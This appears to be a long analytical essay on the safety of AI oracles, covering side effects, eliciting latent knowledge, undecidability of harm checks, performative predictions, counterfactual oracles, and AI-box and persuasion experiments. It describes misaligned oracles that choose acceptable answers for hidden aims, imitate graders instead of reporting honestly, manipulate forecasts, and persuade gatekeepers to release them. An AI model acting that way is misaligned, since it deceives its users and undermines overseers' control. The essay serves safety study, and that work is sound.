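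An oracle is also safer than an Outcome Pump in that its owner can read the plan before anything happens. Nobody would approve a plan whose first step was to blow up the gas main. The argument about wishes therefore applies to oracles only when the harmful step looks harmless or the owner doesn't read far enough to find it. For example, if officials asked for the health budget that added the most years of life, the oracle might cut pain relief in hundreds of small ways, because pain relief adds few years. The officials might not notice those cuts in a ten-thousand-page budget.

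A participant in an online forum described how this could happen to a whole society. An oracle answers precise questions very well for years, and people come to trust it. They then ask it a much vaguer question, such as how to maximise human utility, and follow its advice. The definition of utility contains a mistake that no safety check caught. In one version, the oracle concludes that everybody should become a "happiness automaton". Most people believe it because its earlier answers were true and useful. They force the change on those who object, and humanity later dies out.

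Compulsory happiness is the least plausible part of this story, since it would alarm many people before it began. The change in the type of question is much more believable. A record of good vaccine designs is evidence that the oracle designs vaccines well, but only weak evidence that it will give good advice on a question whose key term people have defined badly. A perfectly accurate oracle would correctly work out the consequences of the bad definition, so users could go wrong without the oracle making any mistake.

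### Questions that seem safe to ask

As a remedy, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2012 that people choose questions whose answers they can check, reverse and understand. A design for a better bulldozer meets these conditions, because engineers can follow how it works, drive a prototype and scrap it if it fails. But nobody could test a design for a new world economy in advance or follow all its parts, and it would be very hard to restore the old economy after people had changed their jobs, debts and laws to suit the new one.

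This rule would prevent many disasters, but it would also exclude much of what people would want from a superintelligence. People could not ask how to redesign a tax system, cool the climate or govern other superintelligences, because the answers would be hard to test at full scale. The rule would also exclude drugs that work for reasons nobody understands, though doctors have often relied on such drugs. Even a vaccine would only partly meet the rule, because a trial can check whether it works but nobody can remove it from fifty million people after they have received it.

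The rule also lets some harmful answers through. CFCs would have passed it in 1930. A chemist could have checked that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, understood its composition and replaced it in any refrigerator where it caused trouble. Those tests covered only the refrigerator and the kitchen, but the damage happened in the stratosphere after the world had released millions of tonnes. Stopping production was possible, but the gas already in the air would last for decades. Similarly, a better bulldozer might pass because it can be scrapped, even though a million cheap ones might clear a great deal of forest first.

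A cautious ministry could therefore act on each answer gradually and watch for trouble before going further. This works for harms that show up quickly and grow in proportion to use, such as a common reaction to a vaccine, but it would not have worked for CFCs. A single city using CFC refrigerators for twenty years would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer, so the trial would have looked like a success.

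### Asking the oracle about side effects

Users who cannot find the side effects themselves could ask the oracle to list them with each recommendation, since it can trace consequences further than they can. A superintelligence asked about CFCs in 1930 might have explained the danger to ozone. People would then only have to judge the harm, which is far easier than discovering it.

Any large plan has more consequences than a person could read about, so the oracle has to choose which ones to list. This brings back the problem of unstated conditions, because an oracle that does not know that people value hospices may leave out a plan's effects on them. The problem is milder here because users can ask follow-up questions, and a long list that includes the main dangers is useful even if it misses some.

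A harder problem is getting the oracle to report the information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Its developers then search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions interfere with the cameras, so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model in some sense has information about the interference, because it had to take it into account to predict the footage, but the developers see only the footage.

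Suppose the developers also train the model to answer questions about what is really happening, and reward the answers that human graders judge correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses that earlier work's terms to describe two ways the model could learn to answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. As long as the graders are right, both give the same answers, so they earn the same rewards.

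A direct translator and a human simulator give different answers to exactly the questions people need the oracle for. If chemists in 1930 had graded an oracle's answers about side effects, they would have marked "this gas is harmless once it leaks" as correct. A direct translator that understood the stratosphere would have lost marks for mentioning ozone, while a human simulator would have earned full marks by repeating what the chemists believed. The simulator would not have been trying to mislead anyone, unlike an oracle that deliberately hid a side effect.

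*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this problem mathematically. It represents the world as a diagram of variables connected by cause and effect, and calls a variable latent if the people asking about it cannot observe it directly. In one example, a system reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about rainfall because they can look rainfall up, but their rewards cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable.

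Some of their results are reassuring. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with the information it needs is truthful exactly when it is honest, so developers could encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers. However, if the graders make mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, then every system that earns the most reward possible in every situation will imitate the graders. The chemists in 1930 would have made such a mistake by marking down every warning about ozone.

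The danger remains even if the graders make no mistakes during training. An honest system and one that imitates the graders would then perform equally well in training, even if the graders would make mistakes in other situations. A training method that does not favor one over the other may produce the imitator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. Nobody can tell from the labels whether the system has learned to find faults or to predict the engineer's verdict.

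This theorem shows only that a dishonest system is possible, without giving a probability. Developers may be able to find methods that favour honest systems over imitators, for instance by basing rewards partly on what they can read from a model's internal workings. The theorem also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier. A superintelligence might understand a side effect in terms that have no human equivalent, and it is unclear what an honest answer would then be.

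There is some evidence that language models contain knowledge their answers don't reflect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier findings that models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and that patterns in their internal activity track whether statements are true. It proposes training a model under graders of varying quality, telling the model how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal grader. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused. But no ideal grader is used in training, so developers would have to rely on the model's prediction of what such a grader would reward.

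Users can partly solve this problem by asking for evidence instead of a verdict. An oracle that suspected CFCs of destroying ozone could describe an experiment with the gas, ozone and an ultraviolet lamp, and chemists could run it without having to trust the oracle. If the suspicion were wrong, they would lose a few weeks. Such experiments make it much easier to check a side effect the oracle names, but they don't reveal the ones it never mentions.

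### Whether a procedure could detect harm automatically

A ministry might prefer an automatic test that reads each answer and rejects the harmful ones. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such test can work for every program a superintelligence might run. Their argument matters most for an oracle when its answer is itself a program, like the one the ministry might use to manage its whole vaccination campaign.

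The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. For any program, one can write a second program that first runs the original in isolation and then harms people. The second program does harm if and only if the original stops. A test that could always tell whether a program would do harm could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

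Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody has proved it. Watching the program run can never show that it is safe, because the next number could always be the exception.

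The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program and always finishes, but it still allows certainty about a particular program or a large class of them. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the general point that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

The theorem doesn't apply to programs with a time limit. If the ministry's program may run for only an hour, a tester can run it in isolation for an hour and see whether it does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle shows that no test that is always right can be much faster in every case. A program could run the test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicted, so any early verdict would be wrong. Finite computers can also be checked in principle, but this can be impossible in practice because even a 300-bit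 memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A test can also avoid this problem by approving only the programs it can show to be safe and rejecting all the others, including many that would have done no harm. Pérez-Acle points out that a widely used checker for small programs that run inside an operating system already works this way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest something similar for AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They prove that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned, but note that developers could build systems from parts already proven to be aligned. They also recommend requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps.

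However, refusal also blocks some safe advice, because any reliable list of safe programs leaves out infinitely many others that are also safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that a system that never makes false claims, and that people trust for this reason, cannot solve some planning problems that people can provably solve. The proof does not show how often such problems would matter to a ministry, and they may be rare.

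The programs that defeat these tests seem to be rare too. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. A superintelligence would not write programs at random, and if it had no ill intent, it would have no reason to write one that contradicts its own test. The greater danger is that an oracle searching millions of programs for one that passes will find one that the test misjudges.

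Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs in their 2016 preprint. They argue that restrictions cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This may be true of the machine, but its users do not have to accept equally unrestricted answers. An oracle can use unrestricted computation to study an epidemic and then give them a vaccine recipe, which is not a program and never has to run forever.

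All these results also assume that somebody has defined harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a perfect definition in their proof, and Pérez-Acle states that the forbidden operation in his theorems is a specified event and "not a model of harm". People designing a test must choose which events it checks for. In 1930 they would have listed fire and poisoning, but they would have had no reason to add the loss of ozone thirty kilometres above the ground.

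## Predictions that change what they predict

Many of the questions people would ask an oracle are about outcomes that depend on what people expect, whereas CFCs would have destroyed ozone whatever anyone had predicted in 1930. If an oracle announces that a bank will probably fail this month, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail because of the announcement. A prediction is called performative if it changes the outcome it predicts because people learn of it and react.

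Such predictions weaken premise 2 of the case for confinement, that nothing follows from an answer until a person chooses to act on it. Each depositor chooses to withdraw money, but none chooses to make the bank fail, and the person who asked for the prediction may only have wanted to know whether it would. Such predictions also make premise 3 harder to defend, because people normally judge a forecaster by whether its forecasts come true, and a forecast that causes a bank to fail passes that test.

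### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with statistics and economic theory alone, because businesses would react to any forecast with enough authority and their reactions would make it wrong. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to make it true, and used a run on a sound bank as an example. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives present-day examples of both effects. A video site that expects a visitor to like a film displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it.

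Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper that year. They pointed out that a forecaster can allow for the reaction and look for a number that will still be correct after people have heard it. Such a number is a self-consistent answer. If A stands for what is already known and B for the event in question, the answer *p* is self-consistent when

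P(B given A and the answer *p*) = *p*.

They proved that a self-consistent answer always exists if the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast itself shifts some votes. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. Somewhere between the two, the forecast must stop being too low and start being too high, and at that point it is exactly right.

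This proof doesn't show how to find the right figure, and it fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that fits a health ministry. Suppose the ministry closes schools whenever its oracle puts the chance of an outbreak at 50% or more, and that closing them always prevents the outbreak while leaving them open always causes it. An outbreak then never follows a forecast of 50% or more and always follows a lower one, so no forecast is self-consistent. The ministry could solve this by reacting more gradually, for instance by closing a few more schools for each extra percentage point in the forecast.

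### Finding a self-consistent forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine an oracle whose profit forecasts influence investors and customers. After a forecast, a company earns 0.7 times what it would have earned without one, plus 0.6 times the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle announces 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so announcing that forecast makes it wrong. A forecast *p* comes true only if *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 10.5. The company then earns 75% more than it would have without a forecast.

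A forecaster can reach 10.5 without knowing the formula. It can announce 6, observe 7.8, announce 7.8 for the next similar company, observe 8.88, and so on. Each update closes 40% of the remaining gap, so after ten updates the forecast is within 0.03 of 10.5.

Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the study of performative prediction in machine learning, worked out when this kind of repeated retraining settles down. Developers fit a model to data and put it into use, people react, and the developers fit a new model to the data that result. The outcome depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as it moves away from the best fit. The smoothness β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the pull on the model during fitting. Retraining converges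 to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the company example, if the forecaster minimises squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6, so retraining converges. If each extra unit of forecast added 1.2 units of profit, every update would raise the forecast by more than the last one did.

Retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails. Under the ministry's rule about schools, a forecaster that learned from the latest outcome would alternate between 100% and 0% forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining can work on a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. But according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, ordinary retraining gets arbitrarily close to the stable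 model without reaching it, so developers stop when the changes become small.

These results apply better to a bank that scores thousands of loan applicants than to a superintelligence. People would probably react strongly to a forecaster they trusted, which would make ε large. Many of the questions they would most want to ask, such as whether a particular war will start, come up only once, so nobody could retrain on the results. A superintelligence would have to work out in advance how people would react to its forecast.

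### When several answers would come true

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a startup founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announced 10%, 80% or 90%, that number would become the company's actual chance of success.

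All three answers are honest, so requiring honesty doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. By answering 10% when it could have answered 90%, the oracle in effect decides that her company will probably fail, though nothing in her question gave it a reason to. A misaligned oracle could use such choices to pursue its own aims, and anyone who checked its record would find no false forecasts. A low-bandwidth oracle could do the same even if its list contained only 10% and 90%.

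An oracle with no aims still needs a way to choose one of the numbers. It might start from the founder's chance of success if it said nothing, which is 40% in Heitzig's worked version of the example. It would then predict her chance after she heard "40%", which is 31%, then her chance after she heard "31%", and so on. The predictions fall to 23% and 17% and eventually approach 10%. If the oracle started anywhere above 80%, they would approach 90% instead. The 80% answer is a tipping point, because the procedure moves away from it if it starts even slightly above or below. Unlike a misaligned oracle, this one wouldn't be trying to make the company fail, but the founder's prospects would still depend on where the calculation started.

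The Scientist AI design has the same difficulty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires the AI's published predictions to be self-consistent and acknowledges that several predictions may qualify, or none.

### Why a reward for accuracy encourages influence

Developers can reward a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster that reports what it believes. Under squared error, a familiar example, a forecaster that announces a 70% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. If it believes 70%, no other report has a lower average penalty. This guarantee depends on the forecast having no effect on the weather.

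*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that affect the outcome. In its example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether depositors will start a run on a bank, and forecasts of 10%, 60% or 90% would each prove accurate once published. Applying squared error to the paper's formula gives these honest forecasts average penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. But the AI can score better by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and lowers the average penalty to 0.054. An AI that cared only about this score would therefore make a bank run very likely and overstate its probability.

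Even a perfect forecaster scores worse when events are uncertain, so it gains by making them more certain, in whichever direction is easier. This incentive requires no hostility toward the bank. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme case that a dead person is much more predictable than a live one.

The incentive exists even if only one answer is self-consistent. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing if the oracle announces 50%, and each ten points added to the forecast raises that chance by two points. The self-consistent answer is 75%, with an average penalty of 0.188. If the oracle announces 83% instead, the bill's chance rises only to 77%, but the average penalty falls slightly, to 0.183. Exaggerating adds a little to the penalty, but making the result less uncertain reduces it by more. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, and distinguish a stable model,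 which fits the data it gives rise to, from one that has the smallest possible error after people react.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, developers can choose a scoring rule that makes the dishonesty as small as they like, but the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more answers, no scoring rule can do this. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The simulations used simple invented worlds, so they give only a rough idea of how large the errors would be in practice.

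A good record of honest forecasts does not rule out harm either. In the bank example, a forecaster that always announced 60% would be exactly right about how often runs happen, yet would leave depositors and the bank with more uncertainty than either of the other honest answers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of whether its stated probabilities match what happens and still have the largest possible error once people have reacted.

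### Whether systems act on the incentive

A system does not necessarily learn everything that would improve its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a simple prediction task in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A model had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But a high guess for one made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way guessed zero, as intended, because each training step corrected only the current error.

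The researchers then trained several models at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Although the goal had not changed, many models now learned to make the high guess, because those that had made their own future easier to predict were more likely to be copied. Moving the models between copies of the task stopped this behaviour, since a model no longer benefited from its earlier guesses. This did not work well in a simulated news service, however.

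The models were tiny and the tests were built to make influence easy, but the results show that developers cannot infer a system's behaviour from its scoring rule alone. Hudson describes other ways a system could come to influence the events it predicts. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Companies might favour forecasters whose predictions came true, and so select the ones that influenced events. A system trained only on past events might infer, once people began to use it, that it could now affect the outcomes.

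Oesterheld and colleagues found that some training methods, including repeated retraining, avoid the incentive. With these methods, the system adjusts its forecast to fit an outcome that it treats as fixed, so it never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause. It ends up with a self-consistent forecast, but which one it reaches depends on where it started, as it did for the founder.

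People could also ask for a forecast for each plan they are considering. Each forecast already assumes their reaction, so it cannot change the outcome in the same way, but it can change which plan they choose. Suppose the ministry has two plans to end an outbreak, one that would work 50% of the time and another that would work 25% of the time. The worse plan's result is easier to predict because that plan usually fails. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore gain by claiming that the better plan works only 20% of the time. The ministry would then choose the worse plan and never discover the lie, because nobody would try the better one.

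Hudson proposes asking at least two oracles and scoring each by how much more accurate it was than the others. If a plan is easy to predict, all the oracles benefit equally, so none gains by steering the ministry towards it. Hudson proves that if each oracle tries only to maximise its own score, the ministry chooses its preferred plan and gets an honest forecast about it. The method also worked in experiments in a toy environment. But two misaligned oracles with a shared aim could give the same false forecast without either scoring worse than the other.

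### A counterfactual oracle

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates an oracle's ability to influence the world from its incentive to do so. In its diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. One runs from the oracle's answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react, so the oracle is able to influence the world. Another runs from the state of the world to the oracle's reward, because developers score the answer against what happened, and this gives the oracle an incentive to influence the world.

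If either arrow is removed, the oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating people. But an oracle whose answers nobody ever reads is useless, and one that never gets a reward has no incentive to be accurate. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke describe in detail, avoids both problems by removing a different arrow on different occasions.

1. Somebody asks the oracle to forecast a quantity F, such as a company's profit in three months' time, and it records a forecast *o*.
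2. A random process decides whether an erasure event E happens. Developers would make this rare, perhaps one question in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule S.

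The reward is therefore R = I·S(F, *o*), where I is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If people read the forecast, the oracle gets zero whatever it wrote, so it gains nothing by influencing them. It is scored only when nobody reads the forecast, and *o* then cannot affect F, so the proper scoring rule works as intended. If S is the negative squared error, −(F − *o*)², the oracle does best by reporting E(F given E), the average value it expects F to take if nobody reads the forecast. Because it must answer before the erasure is decided, people who read the forecast see this same number.

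Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. With a published forecast, they earned 0.7 times this amount plus 0.6 times the forecast, as in the earlier example. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its squared error fell to zero for those forecasts but not for the ones people read, because it had learned what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecasts.

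Under the formula, a perfectly trained network would still forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, and the company would then earn 7.8. Every company would earn 30% more than its forecast, and the typical error over all 26 would be about 4.4, compared with average profits of 12.5 without forecasts. An investor could still use the forecasts to tell which company would earn the most, but not how much it would earn.

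### What a counterfactual oracle cannot answer

The automatic system can reward a forecast only if it can measure the outcome without anyone reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. A ministry could therefore ask about a vaccine it was already planning to test. It could not ask the oracle to design one, because nobody could make the vaccine without reading the design, so the oracle is limited to forecasting.

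After an erasure, people also have to manage without an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, though a ministry in the middle of an outbreak would be tempted to. If the first oracle predicted this, its best forecast would take account of how people would react to the second oracle's answer. The ministry wants to know what would happen if nobody read either forecast, but the first oracle's forecast would include the effects of people reading the second.

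The design also relies on the oracle caring only about the reward its developers give it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it always tries to maximise this reward, and that it would escape if escaping earned the most. An oracle that wanted something else, such as the failure of a particular company, could still choose its forecasts to bring that about, and would lose reward only on the rare occasions when an erasure happened. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show which incentives a reward creates, but not what a system has learned to want.

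Heitzig has a different objection, that the oracle describes a world where nobody reads its answer, and people who read the answer are not in that world. For the founder, a counterfactual oracle would report close to 40%, her chance if the oracle said nothing. After she and her investors read this, her chance would be 31%. The oracle would have answered its question correctly, but the number would be wrong by the time she could use it.

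This objection matters less when people want a warning. If a counterfactual oracle predicts 200,000 infections, the ministry learns roughly what will happen if it does nothing, and it can try to prevent them. A self-consistent answer would take the ministry's response into account. It might be 20,000, and an official who saw only that number might conclude that the outbreak was mild. The counterfactual answer is therefore better for deciding whether to act, though a self-consistent one is more useful for planning around how others will respond to it.

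### A set of answers instead of one number

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since people consult it to be informed, and tries to remove only its freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. A rule fixed in advance determines which set of probabilities the oracle reports.

Even if the oracle had to report the smallest set of probabilities that contains whatever probability results from announcing that set, it would still have to choose what to tell the founder. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet the condition, and neither contains the other. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but would give her no information.

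Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition. A reader who hears a set of probabilities may take only part of it seriously, so the oracle has to consider how people would react to every part. If *f*(C) is the probability that results when people adopt the set C, then C is strongly self-consistent when

C = {*f*(C′) : C′ is part of C}.

Every probability in the set would come true if people adopted some part of the set, and no part would lead to a probability outside it. A part can be the whole set or the empty set, which stands for the oracle saying nothing. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has nothing left to choose. If the answer has no influence on the outcome, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast.

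The oracle can build the set from the bottom up, starting with 40%, the founder's chance if it gives no answer. Announcing 40% would change her chance to 31%, so the oracle adds 31%. It then works out the chances that would result from announcing 31% alone and from announcing 31% and 40% together, adds those, and continues until nothing new appears. In Heitzig's calculation, the final set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. The set leaves out 80% and 90% because her chance with no answer is below the tipping point and the reactions lower it.

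Heitzig also proposes an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes every self-consistent single answer. For the founder, this set runs from 10% to 90%. The worked example assumes that a wide range of probabilities unsettles people and moves her chance back towards 40%. One can use Heitzig's formulas to calculate what would happen to her after each kind of answer.

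| What the founder and her investors hear | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40%, the counterfactual answer | 31% |
| The smallest set, with values from 10% to 40% | 22% |
| The even-handed set, 10% to 90% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |

The smallest set is correct in Heitzig's sense because it contains 22%, but it nearly halves the founder's chance of success compared with not asking. The even-handed set does her almost no harm, but it is so wide that she learns little from it. Heitzig calls the choice between them a real modelling decision, so the discretion has moved from the oracle to its designers. This is an improvement if the oracle is misaligned, because people can inspect a rule in advance and apply it to everyone who asks. But the designers' choice still affects the founder's prospects, and they know nothing about her company.

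The rule also relies on the oracle's estimates of how people would react to sets that it never announces. Nobody can check most of these estimates, because people react only to the set it announces. Even if a misaligned oracle could not choose the answer directly, it might still distort the estimates that the rule uses to calculate it. Heitzig suggests training a network only to predict reactions accurately and leaving the calculation of the set to a separate program. The training would not reward the network for favouring one answer over another, although the network could still be wrong about reactions that were not in its training data.

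## Answers chosen for their effect on the reader, and limits on their length

A fixed rule can remove an oracle's choice among forecasts, but people would also ask it for designs, plans and explanations, for which many different answers would be acceptable. An oracle with its own aims could choose an answer that served those aims. Premise 3 is that people can recognise and refuse harmful answers. That would be harder here than when the harm is an accidental side effect of honest advice, because the oracle would have looked for harmful answers that people will accept.

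### From preferences to a harmful answer

The argument has four steps.

1. A misaligned oracle prefers some futures to others.
2. It can foresee, at least roughly, what would follow from each answer it might give.
3. Its readers would accept any of several answers.
4. So it gives the acceptable answer that leads to the future it prefers, which may be bad for people.

The first step fails if the oracle is only a tool AI, with no goal of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke leave open whether a superintelligence would be one. They assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that values escape above any reward its makers can offer, because a design that is safe with such an oracle should also be safe with less dangerous ones. This is a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't estimate how likely the danger is. Even an apparently harmless goal could give an oracle a reason to choose answers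 for their effect. An oracle that cared only about its share of correct answers over many years would prefer a future in which people gave it easier questions and more computing power.

A confined oracle's foresight is also limited. It may know little about the people who read its answers, and its advice passes through many people before it has much effect. Some distant consequences may be unpredictable even for a superintelligence. These limits are more of an obstacle to plans that depend on how particular ministers or voters will react than to harm built into a product, such as a vaccine with a hidden flaw. The vaccine has that flaw whoever approves it, so the oracle doesn't need to predict anybody in detail.

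The number of answers a reader would accept depends on the question. A number has only one set of prime factors, which anyone can check by multiplying, but if a ministry asks for a plan to end an outbreak, hundreds of plans might pass every test it can run. In the earlier example of a search through plans with hidden harms, one plan in 740 was a disaster, and a stronger search made disasters more likely only if hidden harm tended to accompany measured benefit. A misaligned oracle could search for hidden harm directly, whether or not it accompanied measured benefit. The table uses the same rate of one in 740 and assumes that the plans are independent and that no check catches a disaster.

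| Plans the ministry would accept | Chance that at least one is a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 2% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

An oracle that picked at random from the thousand acceptable plans would cause a disaster one time in 740, while one trying to cause a disaster could do so about three times in four.

An oracle with strong preferences may still have reasons not to act on them. If people traced a disaster to its advice, they might switch it off, so honest answers could serve its aims better for a long time. Its aims might also differ from people's without conflicting with them. A company that sells insulin wants profit, for example, and its customers are usually better off for buying from it. However, the fear of discovery does little to stop an oracle from choosing among correct answers for their effect on the reader, since there is no lie to discover. That fear also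 restrains the oracle less when one answer could achieve everything it wants, because it would not need anybody's trust afterwards.

People may be unable to inspect a superintelligence's preferences or limit its foresight, but they have more control over how many different answers they would accept. They can reduce that number by asking narrower questions and running tests that rule out more of the possible answers.

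### Whether people can be talked into things

Much of the evidence concerns a cruder danger, that a system will argue people into something they would otherwise refuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky staged a test of this in 2002 in reply to people who said they would never let a boxed AI out. He played the AI, and a volunteer who was sure no argument would work played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer anything real in return for release.

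In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two role-plays, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums of money, won one, lost two and stopped. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the role-plays only in a footnote, as informal experiments in which the oracle's side succeeded surprisingly often. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also agreed to keep their conversations private, so nobody else can judge whether the gatekeepers treated the game like a real decision. The games do show that a human could persuade some people who had been certain they could not be persuaded.

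In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion on a much larger scale. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and they registered their plans before collecting data. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a language model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

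The models moved opinion by about 13 points. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more if they persuaded more, but moved opinion by 8.3 points. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still moved opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

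The AI had been answering within a second, in almost 300 words. When the researchers limited it to a human pace and length, about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to make an oracle safer by shortening its answers, although a system that matches the best human debaters is still persuasive.

Participants in the last experiment received a £1 bonus and were asked whether they wanted to donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6.

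Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of either the AI or the humans on donations. Fading would protect a ministry that takes a year to decide, but not one that signs a contract the day it reads the advice.

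### A reader who is on guard

The people in these experiments differed greatly from an expert who suspects the adviser. They were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions they did not have to decide. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and gave them no reason to expect that either would mislead them. Even so, just over half of those who opposed a proposal before talking to the AI still did not support it afterwards. An official with colleagues, a laboratory and a month to think would presumably be harder to persuade.

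Knowledge of the subject gave people only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively much. These were members of the public, so the comparison is weak evidence about specialists. Participants could also hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is more troubling for premise 3. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI may depend more on those who build and deploy it than on its audience, but the builders of a misaligned oracle have already failed to control what it aims for.

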